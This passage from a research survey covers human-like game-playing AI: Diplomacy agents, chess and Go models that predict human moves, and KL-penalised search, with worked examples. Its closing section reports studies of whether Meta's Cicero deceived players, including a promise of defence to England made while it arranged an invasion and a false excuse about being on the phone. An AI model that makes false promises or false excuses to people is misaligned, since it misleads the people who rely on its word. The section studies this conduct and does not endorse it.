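| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started agent | 0.5% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

DORA being a slightly weak player can't explain the first row, because SearchBot would do well among six weak players, and the second row shows that it almost never scores among six DORAs. The clearest case is the two DORAs, which used the same method with different random seeds. Neither should be much stronger than the other, yet each does badly among copies of the other.

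Bakhtin and colleagues trace this to the rule that a support order must match the supported unit's order exactly. Suppose two allies each have an army next to an area that an enemy army holds. Either ally can take the area by moving in while the other supports that move. As in the road example, these two plans are equally good but fail when mixed. If both allies move in, they block each other, and if both give support, nobody attacks.

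A real Diplomacy position has many units and possible targets, so the number of workable plans grows quickly, and each training run settles on its own set of plans. When a single DORA agent plays with players it did not train with, it supports moves that nobody makes and attacks without the support it needs. Self-play has no guarantee in six-player poker either, but self-taught programs have beaten top professionals at it, probably because poker players rarely need to coordinate with another player.

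All the seven-player games were between programs, so they show how DORA fares with agents that learned from people, rather than with people themselves.

The human-started agent did so well against SearchBot partly because its designers limited how much self-play could change it. A fixed clone of human play proposed the orders throughout training, and stopping early produced the best version. The agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. When self-play could change the proposals as well, the score at 300,000 updates was only 18.6%. Longer self-play moved the agent away from conventions it had started with and still needed. Later Diplomacy agents, including Diplodocus and Cicero, addressed this by penalising departures from human play during training.

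## Predicting the moves of real people in chess and Go (2020 to 2026)

A penalty for departing from human play keeps an agent close to how real people play only if the clone used to calculate the penalty is accurate. Chess is the best game for testing how accurate a clone can be, because public records contain more than a billion games between players of every strength.

### Why weakened engines do not play like people

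Chess engines have been far stronger than people for about 20 years, so websites that offer a beatable computer opponent usually limit how far ahead the engine searches. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested whether engines weakened this way also move like people. The study used 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each with a different search depth. It also used eight versions of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, from different stages of its self-play training. Each version predicted human moves in nine sets of games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900.

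Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of the human players' moves, and Leela matched at most 46%. Weakening the engines didn't improve their predictions. The versions of Stockfish that searched deepest were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including players they would easily beat. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

The likely reason is that engines and people make different kinds of mistakes. An engine with a shallow search checks every move up to its depth limit and misses anything beyond it, while a beginner may lose a queen to a one-move threat from across the board. Even a very strong engine often has several moves of nearly equal value, and nothing makes it choose the one that people find natural.

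McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore trained nine clones, called Maia, each on 12 million games from a different rating band. They kept AlphaZero's type of network but chose moves directly from its output, without search. Accuracy ranged from 46% to almost 53%, and was lowest when the clone of 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Unlike the engines, each clone was most accurate for players near its own level. Adding a search of ten simulations lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, although later experiments with a more restrained search found small gains.

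Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, so human mistakes must be partly predictable. For positions that at least ten people had faced, a separate network predicted whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### From Maia to Maia-3

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), the network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of 11 rating bands, and this embedding changes how it processes the position. The network therefore has to learn only once what players of all levels have in common.

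Zhang and colleagues trained Allie, a chess sparring partner, on Lichess games. Allie represents each game as text, with each move as a word. It starts from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and predicts the next move from all the earlier ones and both players' ratings. It also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. One version adds a search that averages 50 simulations per move, with the number for each move depending on the predicted thinking time.

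Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues presented in May 2026, treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input. The network learns how squares relate to each other in a given position, for example which ones are a rook's move apart. The table gives results on the test set from the Allie study.

| Model | Parameters | Uses earlier moves | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating band | 92 million | No | No | 51.6% |
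| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | Yes | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | Yes | No | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 scored higher than both early Maia models, although it was not built to play chess. Its training text may have included many chess games, so Zhang and colleagues treat its score as background rather than a fair comparison.

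In 2024 David Wu released a similar model for Go, a KataGo network that imitates people instead of learning from self-play. Carlson (2026) explains in *Matilda* that its predictions depend on the player's rank or, for professionals, on the year of the game, so it can imitate amateurs of a particular level or the professional style of a particular period. KataGo can also combine this network with its usual search to play strongly in a human style.

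### Why accuracy stops near 50% for weak players

Maia-3 improves most on earlier models when predicting the moves of strong players. For weak players, accuracy levels off at around 50%, and making the network larger barely helps. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' ideas are simple enough for a small network to learn, but their choices are too inconsistent for even a perfect clone to match their moves much more often. The researchers infer this limit from the plateau in accuracy and did not measure it directly. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn, so a larger network still helps.

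The limit also depends on the information the model receives. Earlier moves help because the player's plan can be partly inferred from them. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small version of Maia-3 the seven preceding positions, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%. Giving it 31 made no further difference. Predictions improved more for weak players than for strong ones, perhaps because earlier moves also provide information about the player.

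The version without history still beat Maia-2 by two points with about a fifth of the parameters, so history accounts for only part of the progress since 2024.

Information about the players' clocks also improves move prediction. Maia and Maia-3 learned from games with the most hurried moves removed, and neither receives the remaining time as an input. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two networks of Maia-3's design on games of all speeds. One received both players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves, and the other did not. This information raised accuracy from 55.5% to 56.2% overall, and from 56.6% to 59.1% when players had less than 5% of their starting time left.

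Dziwniel and Lu also sampled moves from each clone and used Stockfish to measure how much worse they were than the best move, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost an average of 60 per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. The clone without clock information had learned a mixture of calm and hurried play, so it played worse than people who had time to think and better than people who didn't. In the most hurried positions, the difference was about 15 hundredths of a pawn.

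People blundered in 11.6% of the positions played under the most time pressure. The clone that received the clock time as input blundered in 11.4% of them, and the clone without it in 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the first clone the same positions but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. Its extra mistakes therefore came from the clock input and not from the kinds of positions that people reach when short of time.

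A larger version that uses the clock predicted moves in games from May 2026 slightly more accurately than Maia-3. It scored 57.9% against 57.5% under Maia-3's own test rules, and 56.8% against 55.5% when the test included fast games and time trouble. *Otter* (2026) describes a much smaller model that takes time and history as inputs, and also reports state-of-the-art accuracy.

### When the most popular move is right

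A clone that always plays its most probable move acts like a majority vote of the players it was trained on, so how well it plays depends on how their mistakes are distributed.

The clone always plays the most popular move. If 60% of players find the right move in a position and the other 40% are split among four mistakes, the clone plays the right move. If only 30% find it and 50% make the same mistake, the clone makes that mistake. But if 30% find it and the other 70% are spread evenly over seven mistakes, the clone still plays the right move, even though most players get the position wrong.

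A *temperature* setting, τ, adjusts move selection between sampling and always taking the top move. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature close to 0 gives nearly all the probability to the top move. The next table shows how often the clone plays the right move after this adjustment.

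| How players choose | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, four mistakes of 10% each | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 30% right, seven mistakes of 10% each | 30% | 56% | 100% |
| 30% right, one mistake of 50%, two of 10% | 30% | 25% | 0% |

Over a whole game, the gains and losses partly cancel out. In a game with 30 positions like the first row and 10 like the last, an average player finds the right move 21 times (0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 10), while a clone that always plays its top move finds it 30 times. If a game has only these two kinds of position, the clone finds more right moves than the player whenever more than 3/7 of them (about 43%) are of the first kind. This comparison assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, which is far from true in chess.

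The Maia results fit this account. The strongest version of Leela chose the move that the clone of 1900-rated players rated most likely in 63% of positions, but it matched at most 46% of the moves people played. The clone's top move therefore matches a superhuman engine's choice much more often than a typical player's move does. Each Maia clone was also usually most accurate at predicting players slightly stronger than those it had learned from, though this may be partly because stronger players are easier to predict.

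### Clones that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a clone can become stronger than every player in its training data. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters on 2023 Lichess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks received the moves as text, without a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

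Each network then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the clones capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but neither exceeded its cap at a temperature of 1. The clone capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

A short proof explains why temperature matters. Suppose k players are equally likely to have made any recorded move, and the clone has learned their average policy perfectly. Let R be a policy's average reward for a single decision. Then

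$$R\!\left(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i\right) = \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is player i's policy. A clone that samples at temperature 1 therefore scores the average of its players and cannot beat the best of them. Some lower temperature will beat the best player if, and only if, always taking the top move does. This is the case for a single player who usually finds the best move but sometimes picks at random. It is also the case for a group in which each player is perfect in one kind of position and random in the others, because their random moves scatter while the correct ones add up.

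Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from large improvements in a few positions. For the clone capped at 1000, the estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points per decision on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so removing a few blunders can make a large difference.

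Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think the third clone failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In positions that came up often, players rated up to 1500 spread their choices over fewer moves than players rated up to 1000 did. On their account, a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated one who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in this way, because the better player also understands things that the weaker one doesn't.

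That explanation is plausible, but the experiment has only three caps, and the network, which plays from the text of the moves without a board, may also have reached its own limit at around 1500. The proof also assumes unlimited data and players who could have faced every position. Most chess positions after about move 15 occur only once, so the network has to estimate how people would have voted in positions that none of them faced.

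Zhang, Zhu and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a clone can find solutions a human expert could not devise. A vote can only select from moves that people already make, so a clone of the backgammon experts of the 1980s would have kept slotting.

### Where clones of strong players fall short

Clones of strong players tend to be weaker than the players they copy. AlphaStar's clone was rated about 2,500 points below the StarCraft players whose winning games it was trained on last. In chess, Zhang and colleagues tested Allie in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The version that adapted its search to the predicted human thinking time differed in strength from its opponents by an average of 49 Elo points. It played nearly evenly against players rated 2500 and did substantially better against them than the versions without search, including one that always played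 the move it rated most likely.

Yet adding search had raised Allie's move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 points, since a few moves can decide a game.

Strong players look ahead. A player may consider a sacrifice, find a reply that refutes it and reject the idea, but the game record contains only the move finally played. A clone has to predict that move in one pass through its network, with a fixed amount of computation. It may recognise that the position looks right for a sacrifice but miss the reply that makes it fail. Choosing the move that most strong players would play does not help in that case, because the network has misjudged which move that is.

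Carlson measured how much of this calculation is missing from Maia-3. The program Matilda takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, has Stockfish evaluate each one, and uses a small extra network to adjust the probabilities. Matilda is trained only to predict the human move, so it does not simply switch to the move Stockfish rates highest.

For players rated above 3000 in blitz (games with a few minutes per player), accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% and the average loss fell by 18.5%. At 2500 to 2600, the loss fell by less than 0.5%. Even above 3000, the human's move was among Maia-3's 16 candidates 99.7% of the time, so Maia-3 is better at identifying the moves to consider than at choosing among them. This fits the idea that experts recognise promising moves, then calculate a few of them.

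The gain was largest, 41%, in positions where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed tactically and the human avoided it. But these positions were selected for agreement between the human and the engine, so an engine's evaluation was bound to help. A better test compares two versions of Matilda that differed only in whether they received the evaluations. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about half a percent at ratings above 2800, so extra training on elite games cannot explain the result.

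Cheating could have produced a similar pattern, since an engine's evaluations make it easier to predict a player who secretly follows the engine. Between 76% and 98% of the positions Carlson first collected from players rated above 3000 came from bots or accounts Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Removing these accounts left only 105 players in that band's test, and the engine's evaluations made 91% of them easier to predict.

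The Go results make cheating a less likely explanation for the general pattern. Carlson repeated the experiment with KataGo's human network and a KataGo search. Search evidence made almost no difference to predictions of strong amateurs' moves, but for professional games it reduced the loss by 1.8% in those from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% in those from 2025. No program in 2014 could have helped a professional, so the earlier professionals must have found the moves themselves.

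A network can still play very strongly in a single pass if it learns from a stronger player. Monroe and colleagues trained a network of Maia-3's design on games that Leela had played with search. The network solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles without searching. A network trained to imitate grandmasters is limited partly by the single pass and partly by its data, because human games are few and show only the move chosen.

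### How people plan in unfamiliar games

Beginners seem to look ahead much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play 40 unfamiliar board games, such as variants of tic-tac-toe with larger boards or an extra opening move, along with tic-tac-toe itself. Each person played any given game only once. The researchers then compared three models of how the players chose their moves:

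- The first picks moves at random.
- The second looks one move ahead, and scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line of pieces and blocks the opponent's. It usually prefers higher-scoring moves but not always.
- The third looks about five moves ahead and judges positions in a more sophisticated way, like models of experienced players.

Over 1,808 matches, the one-move model gave the players' actual moves, on a geometric average, about 1.7 times as much probability as the deeper model did and twice as much as random choice. It was the best of the three in 37 of the 41 games. It did poorly in some games, including tic-tac-toe, which people already know well, and games in which completing a line loses. Near the end of a game, deeper models did about as well as the one-move model.

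Weak chess players may also choose most of their moves after only a brief look ahead. If so, a clone that makes a single pass loses little by leaving out calculation, and the vote can correct the players' scattered errors. That would explain why clones outplay weak players and fall short of strong ones. But these experiments covered only first attempts at simple games, and someone rated 1000 at chess has usually played many games, so the findings may not apply.

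### Models of individual players

Two players with the same rating may still play quite differently. Monroe and colleagues cite research from 2021 showing that a program can reliably recognise people from a few of their games. Moves therefore carry information about who made them, which a model trained to imitate everyone in a rating band averages away.

The first personal models, in 2022, were versions of Maia trained further on one person's games. Carlson reports that they matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of that person's moves than ordinary Maia did, but they needed at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, they were often worse than ordinary Maia. Tang and colleagues estimate that playing 5,000 games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

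Tang and colleagues' method, Maia4All, needs only 20 games from a new player. It first trains Maia-2 on a varied group of players with long records, replacing the embedding for each player's rating band with an individual one. A second network then finds the most similar of these players to the new player. The new player's embedding starts as a copy of that player's, and training adjusts only the embedding to fit the 20 games. Move-prediction accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. Continuing Maia-2's training directly on 20 games had almost no effect.

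Carlson also added a personal embedding to Matilda. It helped most with weak players, reducing the loss by 1.4% for those rated 1000 to 1250, compared with 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Some of the apparent inconsistency among weak players therefore comes from differences between individuals, but these gains are too small to explain most of it.

In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) argue that move-matching accuracy is the wrong way to judge models of individual players, because it penalises a model for reproducing a player's natural variation.

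Their alternative compares the overall distribution of a player's moves with the model's. It reduces the board before and after each move to a point on a two-dimensional map, divides the map into 225 cells, and compares how often the player's and the model's moves fall into each cell. The difference is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. Two sets of games by the same player never differed by more than 0.069, while games by different players always differed by at least 0.101.

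They tested it on 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 with a personal embedding | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

By the new measure, search brought the model much closer to each player's style, though it matched far fewer of their moves. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search and the compression onto a map may simply have smoothed out the differences. The measure is also based on overall frequencies, so a model could score well while choosing the wrong moves in individual positions if its errors balanced out. The model's accuracy was 26%, below even the weakened versions of Stockfish in the Maia study, which suggests that something like this may have happened, though the two studies used different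 games.

The criticism of accuracy is still sound. The average loss avoids the problem, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities, and a program that chooses its moves by search doesn't necessarily provide them.

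## Self-play held close to human behaviour (2021 to 2026)

Clones tend to be weaker than the strong players they copy, and self-taught agents may not share their human partners' conventions. A KL penalty like AlphaStar's is a compromise in which the agent is trained to win but penalised for departing from human play. From 2021, researchers at Meta and their collaborators used such a penalty to build strong agents that people could understand and cooperate with.

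### The penalty in a single decision

Suppose an agent has an estimate Q(a) of how good each action a is, such as its chance of winning. Let τ be the anchor policy, the fixed clone of human play. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

The first part is the expected value of the agent's choice, and λ sets the price of departing from the anchor. The best policy multiplies each anchor probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value:

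$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

In a hypothetical position, people play move A 70% of the time, move B 29% and move C 1%, and the moves have values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. With λ = 0.1, the exponential factors are about 148, 245 and 1,097. Multiplying them by the anchor probabilities gives 104, 71 and 11, and dividing these by their total of 186 gives the second row of the table.

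| Policy | A | B | C | Expected value | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.517 | 0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.531 | 0.08 |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 4.44 |

At λ = 0.1 the agent still plays much as people do, while at λ = 0.02 it almost always plays the move people almost never choose. Two moves are equally likely when the rarer one's advantage equals λ times the logarithm of the ratio of their anchor probabilities. People play A 70 times as often as C, so C needs an advantage of 4.25λ to be as likely as A. Its actual advantage is 0.20, so it overtakes A once λ falls below about 0.047.

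A move that the anchor never plays keeps a probability of zero, however good it is, because zero times any factor is zero. Neural networks rarely give a move a probability of exactly zero, but a one-in-a-million move still needs an advantage of about 14λ to be played as often as a move that people nearly always play.

### Taking the divergence in the other direction

The penalty can also use KL(τ‖π), with the anchor first. The best policy then has a different form:

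$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, λ = 0.1 gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.19 and 0.46, and λ = 0.02 gives 0.07, 0.04 and 0.89. The same λ therefore has quite different effects in the two directions. At 0.02, the agent still plays the popular move A 7% of the time, compared with 0.3% under the first penalty.

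With the anchor first, the divergence is infinite if the agent never plays a move that humans sometimes play, as *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, explains. With the agent first, the divergence is finite. For example, always playing A gives a divergence of −ln 0.70, or 0.36.

The two penalties also have different effects on moves that people never play. Suppose people played A 71% of the time, B 29%, and never C. The agent-first penalty would keep C at zero. The anchor-first penalty with λ = 0.1 would let the agent play C about 45% of the time, because it penalises only the probability taken away from A and B. The agent-first direction is safer for stopping an agent from doing things no person would do, while the anchor-first direction does more to preserve the variety of human play.

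Which direction works better seems to depend on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, got better results with the agent first, probably because the other direction kept the model's choices too varied. In board games, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did not find the exact form of the search penalty critical, as long as it was reasonable.

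### Search with a human prior

AlphaGo's search rule already contains a penalty of the anchor-first kind. Because each simulation goes to the action with the highest total of its evaluation and its clone-based bonus, the totals for the different actions are about equal after many simulations. If α is their common level, N the number of simulations and π(a) the share that action a has received, then approximately

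$$Q(a) + \frac{c\,\tau(a)}{\sqrt{N}\,\pi(a)} = \alpha \quad\text{so}\quad \pi(a) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{\tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

This is the anchor-first solution with λ = c/√N. A larger constant c keeps the search closer to human play. Jacob and colleagues used the general result, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Grill and colleagues, to make clones of human play stronger.

They added a search of 50 simulations to three of the original Maia chess clones and to a Go clone trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table gives the share of human moves that each version matched.

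| Clone | Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | Rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | Rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go clone | Professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. Search made predictions worse in the first Maia study because it used the settings of an ordinary chess engine, which let the search move too far from the clone. A smaller c works better for predicting stronger players, which fits the evidence that they calculate more.

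The same search made the clones much stronger. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between the clone with search and the clone alone. At some settings, the clone with search won more than 90% of the games and still predicted people's moves better than the clone alone did. Both sides sampled their moves, so some of the wins probably came from avoiding occasional blunders, which a lower sampling temperature would also have prevented. The researchers didn't test the programs against people, so the games don't show whether search closed the gap between the clones and the players they copied.

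Carlson's *Matilda* also combines a clone with search, but without a fixed λ. Its extra network starts by reproducing Maia-3's output exactly, then learns from human games how much Stockfish's evaluations should change that output.

### piKL: when everyone moves at once

Search of this kind works when players take turns. In Diplomacy all players submit their orders at the same time, so the value of an order depends on orders that the agent has not seen. Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm called piKL for such games. On each turn it works as follows:

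1. A clone proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program draws one set for every player and uses a value network, trained on human games, to estimate how well each alternative would have done against the orders drawn for the others.
3. It adds these estimates to a running average for each set of orders. It then updates every player's policy with the agent-first formula, using the running averages as the values.
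4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times. The final policy is the average over all the rounds.

The penalty applies to every player in the calculation, so the agent expects the others to stay near human play too. In the example of two drivers on a narrow road, suppose a clone of the local drivers keeps left 90% of the time, and both drivers score 1 if they choose the same side. With λ = 0.5, the only equilibrium has each driver keeping left about 98% of the time, so the penalty rules out the private convention of keeping right. With λ = 0.1, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria again, so a weak penalty can still allow a convention that is incompatible with human play. Even then, an algorithm that starts from the clone will usually settle on left.

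If the anchor gave every action the same probability, piKL would find a quantal response equilibrium, in which players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. The human anchor adds information about which mistakes come more naturally to people.

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages. They measured how accurately it predicted individual orders in 226 human games, and how well one copy scored against six copies of the clone. With λ = 0.1, it predicted orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% better.

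A penalty can raise the score even though it takes the agent away from the action with the highest estimated value, because that estimate depends on what the other players will do. Search without a penalty can predict clever orders that no human-like player would give, and then choose a reply to them. The advantage is small. In games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9% and the comparable search without a penalty 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The clone averaged 7.9%.

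Unlike in chess and Go, the penalised search did not clearly predict people better than the clone alone, but it was still far closer to human play than earlier self-play agents. DORA, which learned without human games, predicted 29.1% of orders, and the related agent that started from human play predicted 37.8%.

### Diplodocus and a range of lambdas

A single λ treats all players as equally ready to abandon their habits. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a range of values. In each round of the calculation, the program draws a λ at random for each player, for example from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The result is like a population in which some players follow habit closely and others mostly choose what works best. In the example with moves A, B and C, a population split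 evenly between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.02 would play A 28% of the time, B 20% and C 52%.

The agent predicts the other players' orders with this mixture but chooses its own with the lowest λ, 0.0001. Its predictions of the others are therefore human-like, while its own play departs from human play where doing so improves its results. On the first turn it uses higher values of λ to make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

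This approach resembles a best response to a clone, but it uses a better model of people. In piKL, the simulated players also favour actions that work, so they blunder less than a clone and have fewer false weaknesses for the agent to exploit.

Bakhtin and colleagues then used this calculation in self-play. Their agent, *Diplodocus*, trains like DORA, except that it chooses its moves during training with the penalised calculation and a fixed anchor. They built a Low version, with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and a High version, with values of 0.01 and 0.1.

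Four agents then played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which. The researchers paid participants by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion. The table lists the agents and the highest-ranked person. The ranking covers the 43 players, human or program, with at least five games. An equal share among the seven players in a game would be 14.3%.

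| Player | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best response to a clone | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large enough to show that human data helped a great deal. The tournament is much weaker evidence about the value of the penalty itself, because the best response to a clone also used human data and finished within the margin of error. Bakhtin and colleagues make the same point, and add that the results do not prove Diplodocus better than the best human players. The methods differ more clearly in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% against a varied population, compared with 18% for the best response and 13%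 for DORA.

Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. All three judged one of the Diplodocus versions the strongest agent and chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

The most direct evidence of the penalty's effect comes from the training runs. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked how well several agents predicted orders in about 630 human games as self-play continued. An agent that started from human play but had no penalty drifted away from human play, as DORA did. Diplodocus-High kept its predictions accurate while its score against six human-like agents rose.

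### Cicero: planned moves that control messages

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. An agent trained from scratch by self-play would have no reason to negotiate in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Meta's agent Cicero, which combines a language model trained on human messages with a planner that uses piKL.

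A language model trained only to imitate Diplomacy players would write plausible messages with little connection to what the agent was about to do. The developers therefore gave it an extra input, the *intent*, which lists the planned moves of the sender and the recipient. The human records contained 12.9 million messages but no intents, so the team had to add them:

1. They trained a model to predict two players' moves from their conversation, using only turns in which another model judged that the players had not lied about their orders.
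2. They used this model to label every message with the moves it seemed to propose. To get a clear answer, they cut off the conversation at that point and inserted a message of agreement.
3. They trained the language model to predict each human message from its label, the board and the conversation so far.
4. During play, the planner supplies the intent, and the language model writes a message to fit it.

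The truthful subset matters in the first step because, if the labels had come from players' actual moves, a player who promised peace and then attacked would have taught the model to write peaceful messages when planning an attack.

Messages also affect the plan, because the anchor policy takes the conversation into account. A promise to retreat raises the probability that the policy assigns to a retreat. In one position, Cicero proposed peace to England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted a retreat with 85% probability and moved its own armies away. When England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its defences. Cicero has no separate lie detector, but it gives a promise less weight if breaking it would benefit the other player, because the planner considers each action's value to that player as well as its probability under the anchor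 policy.

Cicero chooses its own move using a λ of 0.003, which is smaller than the λ it uses to predict other players. With this value, it prefers a move that people would choose a tenth as often as another if the expected score is only about 0.007 higher. Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

In 126 test positions, experts judged 93% of the messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board and conversation but not the intent. Cicero also generates several candidate messages and filters out nonsense, messages that contradict the plan, and messages that would lower the expected value of its planned move. The last filter keeps Cicero from telling an opponent where it is about to attack.

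Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The opponents did not know that a program was playing, and none raised the possibility during a game.

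### Did Cicero deceive people?

The Cicero paper describes the agent as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. On Reddit, the team's account MetaAI_Official said that Cicero may change a plan after discussing it, but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. On this view, a message is honest if it matches Cicero's plan when Cicero sends it.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the game records and disagreed. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of plan can't explain the promise, because Cicero had already arranged the invasion. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement.

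The disagreement is partly about definitions. Park and colleagues count a regular pattern of behaviour as deception if it creates false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Under this definition, a promise can be part of a deceptive pattern even if it matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it.

Cicero can also mislead people in several ways, even though no component is designed to lie. The planner chooses Cicero's intended move only for the current turn, and a model that imitates human play fills in later turns, so a promise about a future turn may have little to do with what the planner chooses when that turn comes. The filter that removes messages likely to hurt Cicero's position can also block a frank warning and let a reassuring message through. Either mechanism could have contributed to the North Sea exchange, but the published examples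 do not show which did.

Intents also cover only moves in the game, so the planner had no control over other parts of the conversation. When Cicero went offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This false statement came from imitating human players, who do write such things, rather than from trying to win.

According to an agency report in the Taipei Times (2024), Meta did not contest the claim about deception and said Cicero was purely a research project that it did not plan to use in its products.

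*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero misled people in 24 new games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. Everyone knew that programs were playing. People entered their planned moves before each negotiation, and marked their own lies and any messages from others that they believed to be lies. Another program compared the moves players promised with the moves they made.

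| | Cicero | People |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to people that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that people took to be lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to persuade people that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero appeared to break fewer commitments than people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. They also marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 of their messages to other people, though they sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other.

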